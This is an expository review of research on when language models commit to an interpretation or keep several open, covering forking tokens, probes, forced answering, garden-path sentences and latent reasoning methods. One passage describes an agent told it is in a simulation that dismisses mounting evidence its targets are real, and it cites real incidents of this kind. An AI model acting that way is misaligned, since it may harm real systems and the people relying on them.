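# Keeping several interpretations open or committing early in language models

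## What it means to keep several interpretations open

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use these models to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks on a computer. Much of their input can mean more than one thing. A request to "clean up this folder" may mean sorting the files or deleting them, and a server on a network may be a practice target or belong to a real business. An *interpretation* is an account of what a request, text or situation is, and the right response depends on which account is correct. A model can settle on one interpretation immediately or keep several open while evidence comes in. *Commitment* is the point after which its answer, stated belief or course of action no longer changes.

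The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows two models' replies to a riddle about something dark in the morning light, which lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. One model answers "sugar cube" in its first line and spends the rest of the reply fitting the riddle to sugar, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. The other considers what each line might mean, tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. The sugar cube reply shows no hesitation and explains every line, but such explanations are easy to produce once an answer has been chosen.

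### One token at a time

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a probable one, and adds it to the text, which becomes the input for the next step. A model can later correct a mistake, but in ordinary use the mistake stays in its input along with the correction.

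A single token can determine a model's answer this way. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model naming the British head of state. It names Queen Elizabeth if it has written that the current year is 2021, and King Charles if it has written 2024. To find such forks, they took a finished answer from GPT-3.5, now an old model, and at each token swapped in the other tokens that had a fair probability there, then had the model finish the text many times. On one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, when its probability collapsed and a wrong answer, Mia Sara, became the most likely. The last words of an answer are nearly certain given everything before them, so a model can look sure of a conclusion that depended on a choice between about equally likely tokens two sentences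 earlier.

Most tokens do not require a choice between several plausible continuations. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards correct answers. The earlier and later versions preferred different tokens at only 1 to 4 per cent of positions, and at those positions the earlier version had spread its probability over several continuations. When the researchers replaced only those tokens with the later version's choices, the earlier version matched the later one's score. Random replacements did not help. In mathematics, at least, much of what this training adds seems to be the ability to choose the right continuation at a few uncertain points.

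A *chain of thought* is the text a model writes to reason before it answers. Developers train many current models to write one because it improves results on hard problems, though it takes more computation. The model's own words become its input, so an alternative interpretation it has written down can affect everything it writes afterwards. If the model never writes an alternative down, that alternative can remain available only in the numbers the model computes along the way.

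An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reading their results. Its input grows to include the effects of its earlier actions as well as the text it wrote. If an agent takes the folder request to mean deletion, its input a few steps later will show an empty folder.

### Internal state, stated reasoning and action

A model can commit in its internal state, its stated reasoning or its action, and not necessarily at the same time in each. The internal state consists of activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token. The stated reasoning is the chain of thought, and the action is the answer or the tool call. Researchers read the internal state with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations, such as the model's final answer. They also use *forced answering*, in which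 they cut off the chain of thought and make the model answer immediately, to see what answer it would give at that point.

A model can settle on an answer while its text still looks undecided. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes and forced answering with a second model that saw only the chain of thought and judged whether it pointed to an answer yet. On multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probes could predict the eventual answer early on, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and internal state progressed almost together. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the mismatch was also smaller on the hard questions, but only by about half. An undecided tone is therefore poor evidence that a model is undecided when the question is easy, though it is better evidence when the question is hard.

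A model can lean towards an action even before it writes any text. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, using activations from just before the first token of reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. To test whether the signal affected the model's decision, the researchers added to the activations a set of numbers that pushes the model towards calling a tool. In one example, the user asks for a children's song, but the only available tool sets the volume. Normally the model explained that it could not play the song. With the added numbers, it set the volume to 100, and its chain of thought argued for doing so. Still, the early reading agreed with the reading at the end of the reasoning in only a little over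 80 per cent of cases, which leaves the reasoning some room to change the outcome and makes the early signal a strong leaning rather than a commitment.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks belief, text and action in a single setting. An agent moves through a small grid, drawn in text, where it must fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. The researchers forced the agent to answer at many points along each chain of thought and found that its preferred move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through. When the text contained an explicit decision, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

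Measured with probes, the agent's picture of its surroundings appeared more uncertain after reasoning than before. But the probes also became much worse at locating the agent, so some of this uncertainty may come from the probes themselves. When the researchers asked the model about its surroundings, its answers grew more certain close to the commitment, though changes in those answers did not consistently account for changes in the preferred move. In three failures that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model chose a direction even though it correctly answered in a separate query that a wall blocked the way.

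The same split between belief and action appears outside grids. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that models get lower payoffs in games than they could by acting on their own beliefs, even when they have stated those beliefs. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test of agents on long-running business decisions, separately measures whether an agent recognises that demand has shifted and whether it acts on that, because an agent may state the correct diagnosis and then do the wrong thing.

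The claim that a model "kept an open mind" is incomplete unless we know where it did so, for example in its chain of thought or in its actions. If the model has already settled on an action, weighing several readings of the request in its chain of thought won't affect the user. But an agent that has acted on one reading may still consider another possible and turn back when it sees the next result.

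### Bayes' rule and the agent in the simulation

An interpretation becomes a *hypothesis* once someone states it precisely enough to say how likely each piece of evidence would be if it were true. Bayes' rule then fixes how far a belief should move. With two hypotheses its odds form is the easiest to use:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior* odds compare the probabilities of the two hypotheses before the evidence, and the *posterior* odds compare them afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favors neither hypothesis.

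Suppose an operator tells an agent that it is working in a simulation. The agent assigns a 5 per cent probability to the systems it is touching being real, or odds of 1 to 19. It then makes five observations, each three times as likely if the systems are real as if they are simulated. If the observations are independent, together they multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243.

| Observations so far | Odds, real to simulated | Probability of "real" |
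|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 : 19 | 14% |
| 2 | 9 : 19 | 32% |
| 3 | 27 : 19 | 59% |
| 4 | 81 : 19 | 81% |
| 5 | 243 : 19 | 93% |

Each observation here is modest evidence, so the agent's belief passes 50% at the third one only because the agent kept the evidence from the first two.

An agent could instead respond to each of the same five observations by noting that it is consistent with a simulation. That is true, since a simulation can contain realistic details. But an agent that stops there has given each observation a ratio of 1, so it stays at 5 per cent. Something similar happened in real incidents that Anthropic reported in 2026. The agent has considered only how well the evidence fits one hypothesis, while the rule requires comparing that with how well it fits the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats this comparison as central to the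 subject, since evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. The sugar cube answer has the same problem, because every line of the riddle can be made to fit it but fits a coffee bean better.

The figure of 93 per cent holds only if the five observations are independent. If they all come from one source, for example as pages on the same server, a simulation that gets the first page right will probably get the others right too. Together, the five observations might then count for little more than a single factor of 3, which gives 14 per cent.

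The likelihood ratio also depends on what "simulation" means. A perfect replica of the real world would produce each of these observations just as often as the real world does, so the ratio between those two hypotheses is 1. But perfect replicas are rare, so the replica should have a low prior. Suppose the original 95 per cent consists of 94 for an ordinary test and 1 for a perfect replica, and the factor of 3 applies only against the ordinary test. After five observations, the agent should give about 78 per cent to "real", 16 to the replica and 6 to the ordinary test. The replica has gained on the ordinary test but not on reality, which is still five times as probable. An agent that moves from "ordinary test" to "replica" as the evidence mounts, and keeps the full 95 per cent throughout, is wrongly giving the replica the ordinary test's prior.

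A probability above zero is not enough to keep an interpretation open. The agent stuck at 5 per cent never ruled out that the systems were real, but it read the evidence in a way that could never raise that probability.

### Why commit at all

An agent can divide its belief between several interpretations, but it has to choose a single action. The agent in the grid can give 60 per cent probability to one account of where it is and 40 per cent to another, but it still has to move either left or right.

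Limited computation also restricts how many interpretations a learner can keep open. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) models how people learn rules from examples. It starts from the fact that infinitely many hypotheses could explain the data, so a person can consider only a small set. People who see the numbers 30, 31 and 33 infer a rule like "numbers around 30", and they keep it even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow and point to multiples of 3. If the 31 comes late in the sequence, they settle on multiples of 3 and ignore the 31. Early examples influence people more when they must memorise other numbers at the same time. The model reproduced that effect when the researchers cut the number of hypotheses it tracked from 70 to 20.

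Considering only a few possibilities is still sometimes the best policy. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, find that when sampling possibilities takes time, making many quick decisions from very few samples may be the best long-run strategy. *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021) reports a related result, that a chooser with little capacity for examining options does best by sampling exactly five, whatever the prior. The argument for many quick decisions depends on repetition, because later decisions have to make up for the bad ones, so it doesn't apply to an agent about to delete the only copy of a folder.

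At most one of ten mutually exclusive explanations is true, and time spent on the other nine is useful only if it changes what somebody does.

People were advised to resist early commitment long before language models existed. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist T. C. Chamberlin urged investigators to develop every tenable explanation side by side, because a person with a single theory grows fond of it and starts to notice mainly the facts that suit it. Doctors make a related error, called *premature closure*, when they accept an early diagnosis and stop considering others too soon. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 students written cases and found that a misleading detail near the start cut their accuracy from 0.27 to 0.11 and made them read faster. Instructions to work quickly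 and trust first impressions may have enlarged the effect. Knowing about the error does not seem to prevent it, since Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, sees little evidence that teaching people about biases reduces them.

Chamberlin also saw a danger in keeping several interpretations open. Someone who responds to every small piece of evidence may keep changing their mind, and a person who sticks to a mediocre plan can end up ahead of one who wavers between good ones. He also noted that words can express only one line of thought at a time, which is a difficulty for a system that reasons by writing one token after another. The question, then, is when keeping interpretations open improves a decision and when it only delays or weakens it.

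## How competing interpretations are represented inside a model

Some sentences stay ambiguous until a late word. In *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods*, the deer seems to be what the man hunted until the reader reaches "ran", which needs "the deer" as its subject. Linguists call these *garden-path sentences* because they first mislead the reader. They are useful for studying competing interpretations because they have two clear readings and researchers know exactly which word decides between them.

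### Two readings at once

Sampling many completions of an ambiguous opening can show whether a model is following one reading or both. Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, did this with an older type of network and with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In one opening, "The employees understood the contract", the contract can be the thing understood or the subject of a new clause ("would be changed very soon"). They sampled 100 completions of each opening and used an automatic parser to sort them by reading. The share of completions with each reading was their estimate of the probability the model gave it. For openings of this kind, GPT-2 started a new clause in 27% of completions on average. For openings like the one about the deer, only 3% of its completions followed the less obvious reading.

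The sampling method also affects these shares. When Aina and Linzen restricted sampling to the more probable words, the 27% share fell to as low as 22%. Many applications restrict sampling this way, so their output can look less ambiguous than the model's probabilities.

A model could produce both kinds of completion without representing two structures, if it has only learned that "was" sometimes follows "the song". Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, therefore looked at the activations of Pythia-70m, a very small model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses activations as a few active *features* out of many thousands. People can often name what a feature responds to, and here some features responded to grammatical subjects and others to objects. In an opening such as "After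 the politician signed the bill", more than half of the features for each reading were active at the same time, at similar average strengths.

Hanna and Mueller then changed the features to see whether the model relied on them. They reversed the model's preference between the readings by turning the subject features up, turning the object features off, and adjusting the features that mark the end of a clause. Changing the same number of random features did nothing. But these features are only part of the mechanism. On a score where 1 means that the selected features reproduce the whole model's preference, the features scored 0.20 for one type of sentence, which is too low, and 3.48 for the other, which is far too high.

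Keeping several readings of a sentence open should lead a model to assign a higher probability to the word that settles which reading is correct. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) tests this with models that build explicit parses. As expected, models that could hold fewer parses assigned that word a lower probability. But the largest effects were still orders of magnitude smaller than those in human readers, even when the researchers removed the correct parse from the model's options. People's difficulty probably comes partly from the work of revising a reading, which word probabilities don't measure.

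### What happens to the losing reading

Once "began" appears in "As the couple danced the tango began", the only grammatical reading has "the tango" as its subject. Aina and Linzen nevertheless found traces of the other reading, in which the couple danced the tango. GPT-2 sometimes continued the sentence with ", the paparazzi swooned", as if the main clause had not yet started. About a quarter of its completions had this error when the verb was the only clue to the correct reading, but almost none did when there was also a comma after "danced".

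*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation for this persistence. Most current language models are *transformers*, in which later tokens retrieve information from the activations of earlier ones through a mechanism called *attention*. When the model reaches "ran", it has already computed its activations for "the deer" based on the reading in which the man hunted it, and it does not go back to change them.

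To test the effect on later text, Ding gave models a garden-path sentence followed by the start of an unrelated one, such as "While the nurse washed", and measured the odds that they would treat the next noun as the thing washed. After controls for the missing comma and the choice of verb, the garden-path sentence roughly doubled those odds, averaged over 22 models. On a logarithmic scale, this was about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the noun really was the object.

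Ding then replaced the activations for "the deer" with ones computed from a version with a comma after "hunted", which makes the deer a subject from the start. This removed about two thirds of the effect across nine models, and almost all of it in the two largest, with 32 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Replacing the activations for "ran into the woods" removed almost none. Those later activations instead primed the model for the correct structure in the next sentence. Both readings therefore kept influencing the text, from different places in the input.

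Facts that a text has withdrawn can also continue to influence a model's predictions. Ding gave models statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, the withdrawn day still affected later predictions, with its odds against the correct day roughly 2 to 10 times higher than after a baseline text. The baseline also mentioned Thursday, but as the day of a dinner, so the word's appearance alone does not explain the effect. The shift in odds does not necessarily change the model's answer, but it does mean that adding a correction works less well than deleting the mistake, at least in the open models Ding tested.

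Asking the model which reading it took does not reliably reveal this influence. After garden-path sentences, models often wrongly answer questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?", and in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, reached only 78% accuracy. Ding found that the sentences that produced more wrong answers were not the ones with more influence on later text. In Gemma-2-2b, which is somewhat larger than Pythia, Hanna and Mueller found that the features used to answer such questions barely overlapped with those used to process the sentence, and that many of the answering features simply favoured the word "Yes".

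### Twenty questions

A dialogue model can leave more than grammar undecided. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses the game of twenty questions as an example. One player thinks of an object, and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A person who plays fairly chooses an object at the start. A model told to "think of an object" need not choose one, because it can play by giving answers that fit its earlier answers.

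Suppose a model playing twenty questions has answered that its object is made of metal, isn't alive and fits in a pocket. The player gives up, and the model names a key. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model may name a coin instead, which fits the same answers. If the model had settled on a key at the start, it would have named a key both times.

Shanahan and colleagues describe a dialogue model's character in the same way. The conversation so far is compatible with many characters, and each new piece of text rules some out. They call the probability distribution over these characters a *superposition of simulacra*, where a simulacrum is a character the model can play. Their account concerns models that haven't yet had the training that gives an assistant a steadier personality. They also point out that a model could avoid the problem by recording its object in hidden notes,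 which a model with a private chain of thought can now do.

The revealed object changed, so the earlier text had not determined it. The model may have represented both a key and a coin before the reveal, or neither until it had to name something. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether the characters exist inside the model. The garden-path experiments give stronger evidence that a model represents competing interpretations internally, because the researchers found features for each reading and changed the model's preference by altering them.

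### How one vector can hold several branches

A model that reasons in words must choose one token at each step. A model that uses *continuous thoughts* instead passes each reasoning step on as a vector, a list of numbers, which could in principle represent several alternatives at once.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a small transformer can solve a search problem by keeping several possibilities in a single vector. The model is given a graph, which is a set of points joined by one-way arrows, along with a starting point and two candidate destinations. It must identify the one that the arrows lead to from the starting point. Each point has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. If the model adds several of these vectors together, it can still check whether a given point is included by taking the *inner product* of that point's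 vector with the sum. The result is positive if the point is included and zero if it is not.

In their construction, the thought after c steps is

t(c) = (1/√N) × Σ v

where the sum runs over the vectors v of all N points that the model can reach within c steps, and the square root keeps the length at 1. Take a graph with arrows from A to B, A to C, B to D and C to E, and a separate arrow from F to G. The model starts at A and must choose between E and G.

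1. The first thought is just A. The network's first layer copies the two ends of each arrow into a single position, so that later steps can look them up together.
2. The second layer compares the thought with the start of every arrow. The arrows from A match, so it adds B and C. A filter then removes small stray values and makes the weights equal, which gives (A + B + C)/√3.
3. At the next step the arrows from B and C match at the same time. The thought becomes (A + B + C + D + E)/√5.
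4. To answer, the model compares the thought with the two candidates. The inner product is 1/√5, or about 0.45, for E and zero for G, so it answers E.

A model reasoning in words might follow B to D, reach a dead end and have to go back and try C. The construction needs no more steps than the longest distance in the graph. For a transformer with a fixed number of layers that reasons in words, the best known bound is on the order of n² steps for a graph of n points, though nobody has proved that it needs that many. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model with continuous thoughts that solved nearly all their puzzles. A model of the same size that reasoned in words solved about 75%, and guessing would solve 50%.

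### Coconut and Soft Thinking

Zhu and colleagues analysed Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), a method that Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. A model normally converts its last activations into probabilities for the next token. Coconut instead feeds those activations, called continuous thoughts, directly back in as the next input. Training begins with written solutions and replaces more and more of their steps with continuous thoughts, starting with the first step.

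Hao and colleagues tested this on ProsQA, a set of graph puzzles that use invented words, such as "every dax is a wug and every wug is a blicket." A GPT-2 model trained with Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. On school mathematics problems it did worse, scoring 34.1% against 42.9% for written reasoning.

To see what a continuous thought contained, Hao and colleagues interrupted the process and made the model continue in words. In one puzzle, the most probable next concept after the first thought was "lempus", with probability 0.33. After the second thought it was "rorpus", on a different branch, with probability 0.87. This looks like a search that kept the second branch available while the first was ahead. But a version trained with a fixed pause symbol in place of each continuous thought scored 96.6% on these puzzles, so good results on them are weak evidence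 that the thoughts hold several branches.

Soft Thinking, a method from 2025, requires no extra training. It builds the next input from the probabilities the model has already computed:

next input = Σ p(k) × e(k)

Here p(k) is the probability of token k, e(k) is its *embedding*, the vector that normally represents that token at the input, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "left" plus 0.4 times the vector for "right".

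### Whether models use the alternatives

A vector can contain two alternatives even if the model uses only one of them. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested this for both methods. For Soft Thinking they used QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason in words. At regular intervals they replaced the mixed input with its single most probable token and compared the resulting activations. The *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, averaged 0.996, so the model processed the mixtures almost exactly as it would have processed the single tokens.

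Part of the reason is that the model had nearly settled on one token before Soft Thinking combined anything. The average uncertainty in the token weights was about that of a 95-to-5 split between two tokens. To test whether a model would also narrow an even mixture, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave another model, Pythia-1B, mixtures of random tokens in equal parts. Its predictions still narrowed sharply in the last layers, while those of the same network with random weights stayed spread out. The narrowing also grew stronger during training, which suggests that models learn it from predicting one next token at a time.

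One experiment removed Coconut's continuous thoughts and measured how often the model still solved the ProsQA puzzles. The models trained from scratch were given a simplified version of the task.

| Model | With continuous thoughts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
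| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned models had learned from ordinary text before the Coconut training, and they lost at most 1 percentage point. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer was already the most probable entity at the first thought and remained so at every later thought. The model seems to have found the answer in a single pass over the question and then copied it from thought to thought.

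Only the models trained from scratch depended on the thoughts. Their intermediate steps favoured the correct next point but left substantial probability on the wrong neighbours, as expected in a search over several branches. The fall in accuracy to 13.8% probably overstates how much information the thoughts carried. Guessing between the two candidates would give 50%, so removing the thoughts must also have disrupted how the model answers. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained three more models of this size, accuracy averaged 96.0% with the thoughts and 30.9% without them.

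Width, the number of values in each vector, mattered more than the number of layers. Models with 64 values or fewer never reached 70%, however many layers they had, and gained little or nothing from their continuous thoughts. This fits the proof by Zhu and colleagues, in which each point needs its own direction.

The shortcut in fine-tuned models may depend on how they are trained. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) also found that Coconut went straight to the final answer, but changing the mix of training examples reduced the problem and raised accuracy. Adding more valid solutions does not seem to be enough, since *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which Coconut did not benefit from them.

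Even when continuous thoughts affect a model's output, they do not necessarily contain competing answers. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), removing a single continuous step could change the final decision. The step may have held several hypotheses, or it may have passed along an answer the model had already chosen.

### The claim of three or four paths

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, reach a more positive conclusion with a method called Latent-SFT. It uses weighted sums of embeddings, as Soft Thinking does, but trains the model to produce them. Each sum has to capture a stretch of written reasoning well enough for the model to reconstruct what comes next. On four sets of mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter model averaged 55.8% with Latent-SFT and 53.8% with written reasoning. Latent-SFT used about 10 reasoning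 steps, compared with 56 tokens for written reasoning.

Deng and colleagues report that this reasoning follows roughly three to four paths at once. To count them, they had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to each problem. They then scored each solution by how much probability the model gave to its tokens at the matching steps, and turned the scores into shares P that add up to 1. The effective number of paths is

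N = exp(−Σ P log P)

which is 1 if one solution has the whole share and 4 if four solutions have equal shares.

This measures something different from the tests by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. One solution computes 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and then 9 × 2 = 18. Another computes 3 + 4 = 7 and then (16 − 7) × 2 = 18. The two solutions share most of their numbers, so a model following only the first would also give probability to much of the second. Deng and colleagues allow for some overlap by counting only values above 1.7 as evidence of parallel reasoning, but a fixed threshold can't show how much of the remaining score comes from shared tokens.

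Deng and colleagues also counted paths without intervening on the model. They compared its probabilities with a list of solutions, while Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the continuous thoughts to see whether the answer depended on them. The two groups studied different models too, and Latent-SFT trains its models to produce mixtures, while Soft Thinking does not. Latent-SFT may follow several paths, but showing this would require something like removing one path's tokens from the mixture and checking that the model could still finish by another.

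### Next words and rival accounts

Uncertainty about the next word can be separate from uncertainty about the situation. A model asked to clean up a folder may be split evenly between starting its reply with "Sure" and "Certainly" while treating the request as deletion in both cases. It may also be nearly certain of its first word without having settled whether to sort the files or delete them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that many of the Soft Thinking mixtures combined punctuation or formatting characters, such as two kinds of opening bracket. They doubt that mixing tokens is desirable and suggest that useful parallel exploration would have to involve whole reasoning strategies.

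The graph search keeps meaningful alternatives, but they are not competing explanations of the same facts. Every point in the vector is reachable, and in the mathematical construction all the points have equal weight and none ever drops out. The solutions to the egg problem are also compatible, since they all arrive at 18. Interpretations do compete when an agent is unsure whether a server is real or simulated, because only one can be true. Methods that write hypotheses out in words can give each an explicit probability, but the weights in a mixture of token vectors are not guaranteed to behave like probabilities.

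The readings of a garden-path sentence compete more directly, since the deer cannot be both the object of "hunted" and the subject of "ran". Hanna and Mueller found features for both readings, but leave open whether the model has any mechanism for detecting that the two conflict. Without one, an agent could represent both meanings of "clean up this folder" in its activations and still delete the files without asking which the user meant.

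## When and why a model fixes its answer during reasoning

When a model fixes its answer before its chain of thought ends, the answer is worse only if further reasoning could have improved it. Most of what researchers know about when models settle on an answer comes from forced answering.

### How forced answering works

Researchers let the model finish its chain of thought, then cut copies of the chain at many points, for example after every sentence. They add the marker that normally ends the reasoning and an opening such as "Therefore, the final answer is" to each copy, and record what the model writes next. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used such cuts to look for reasoning that a model writes when its conclusion is already inevitable. If including later sentences doesn't change the answer, those sentences probably did not produce it.

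Suppose a model is forced to answer a multiple-choice question at seven successively later cuts in its reasoning, and its answers are C, C, B, C, D, D and D. The single B is a brief flip. The answer changes for the last time at the fifth cut, so this method places the model's commitment there.

Forced answers depend on what the model has written. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut the reasoning chains of five models at every tenth of their length. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models' accuracy ranged from 31% to 42% without reasoning and from 49% to 73% with the full chain. When they substituted an equally long piece of the model's reasoning about a different question, accuracy barely rose and sometimes fell by as much as 18 percentage points. Shuffling the original tokens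 preserved only a small part of the gain.

Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning shows the answer it would give at that point, which is not always the answer it would reach if it continued. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) took reasoning chains in which a small model already had the right answer to a mathematics problem and inserted a sentence announcing an error and giving a wrong answer. The model was right in 32.2% of cases when forced to answer immediately and in 93.6% when allowed to continue, almost the same as without the false correction. Forced answers alone would have suggested that the model had switched to a different answer.

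*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests separately whether a model can give the correct answer when its reasoning is cut off at a given point and whether it still gives that answer at every later cutoff. Only the second test indicates commitment, and it requires the whole reasoning chain, so this method can identify when a model committed only after the reasoning is complete.

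A forced answer may also simply copy the last answer stated in the text. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) kept a correct line of reasoning but put a wrong answer in the reasoning's final sentence. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time, while the larger Qwen 2.5-32B did so in 1% of cases. So in some models, a sudden change in the forced answer may mean only that an answer has just appeared in the text.

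### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made three models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning chains, confidence in the forced answer was mostly near either its starting or its final level. The largest rise from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They call the sentence with the largest rise the *commitment boundary*. It often came after only 13–23% of the chain in Gemma 4 and after 43–68% in GPT-OSS-20B.

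In many chains, GPT-OSS-20B held one or more wrong guesses with fair confidence before the boundary and then dropped them. Separate attempts at the same problem mostly produced the same wrong guesses, and chains with such guesses were more than twice as long as the others. After the boundary, the text often kept hedging and rechecking, but the answer hardly ever changed. The method records only the leading answer at each cut, so it can't show whether the model kept a dropped guess as an alternative.

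Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text after the boundary had any effect by altering numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's chains by up to 5. When they altered a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before it and removed the later text, the answer stayed the same in only 61%. With half of the numbers altered, the figures were 72% and 27%, so the later text had some effect. The comparison may understate its importance, because the model could still read the intact reasoning before the boundary when the later numbers were altered.

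Scalena and colleagues then trained a probe to detect the boundary from the model's activations and stopped the reasoning there. This saved up to 55% of the tokens, but accuracy sometimes fell by more than the negligible amount they describe. On one set of mathematics problems, stopping at the first signal saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the full accuracy, while waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On the logic puzzles, stopping early saved just 6% of the tokens and reduced accuracy from 97% to 86%.

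Scalena and colleagues excluded chains in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, so their figures cannot show how often a model can do this. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes such questions. Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed in only 32% of queries, and after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The 32% averages over very different tasks. The table gives the share of questions on which the forced answer never changed, ignoring brief flips.

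| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 23.5% | 14.6% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 97.3% |
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 96.1% |

The model's answer usually changes when it has to calculate. Its choice of tool almost never changes, which fits the early leaning towards tool calls that Esakkiraja and colleagues found with probes. The right tool may also have been obvious in most of these tasks.

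### Measuring a preference without cutting the chain

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give commitment an exact definition for questions with a fixed set of answers. For a yes-or-no question they compute, at every token,

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where P is the probability that the model would continue with that verdict at that point. The model has committed at the first token where δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to about 88% confidence, provided that the preference does not flip before the answer becomes visible. The *lead* is the number of tokens from there to the visible answer.

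Zhang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, answer questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, with the verdict at the end of a five-line reply. The verdict appeared after about 37 to 54 tokens, and the model's preference for one answer settled on average 17 to 31 tokens earlier. This preference predicted the model's answer even when it was wrong. But the model had to fill in the other lines before the verdict, so a lead of this size does not show that it skipped any reasoning. Altering the activations could shift the preference without reliably changing the answer the model wrote.

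In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a model's final answer would be wrong, using only the model's uncertainty about each token, measured from the token probabilities of one ordinary reasoning chain. In what they call *committed failure*, the opening of the chain predicts errors better than the whole chain does, as if the model had taken a wrong path early and the rest added only noise. In *persistent uncertainty*, the whole chain predicts errors best.

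Of 23 combinations of a model and a benchmark, 14 showed committed failure and nine showed persistent uncertainty. GPT-OSS-20B appeared in both groups, depending on the benchmark. The evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is modest. The advantage of the early part averaged 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in most of the 14 cases it was within the margin of error. Thoria and colleagues classified cases as committed failure because they favoured the early part, so the fact that all 14 did so is not confirmation.

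### Premature confidence and flawed reasoning

If a model has its answer before it reasons, the reasoning may be worse, because the answer doesn't depend on it. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for this in two models with 32 billion parameters in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*. They cut each chain of reasoning at eleven checkpoints, from 0% to 100% of its length, made the model answer several times at each one, and recorded the share of answers that matched its final answer. If the share climbs from low to high, the answer seems to develop along with the reasoning. *Premature confidence* means that the share starts high and stays high.

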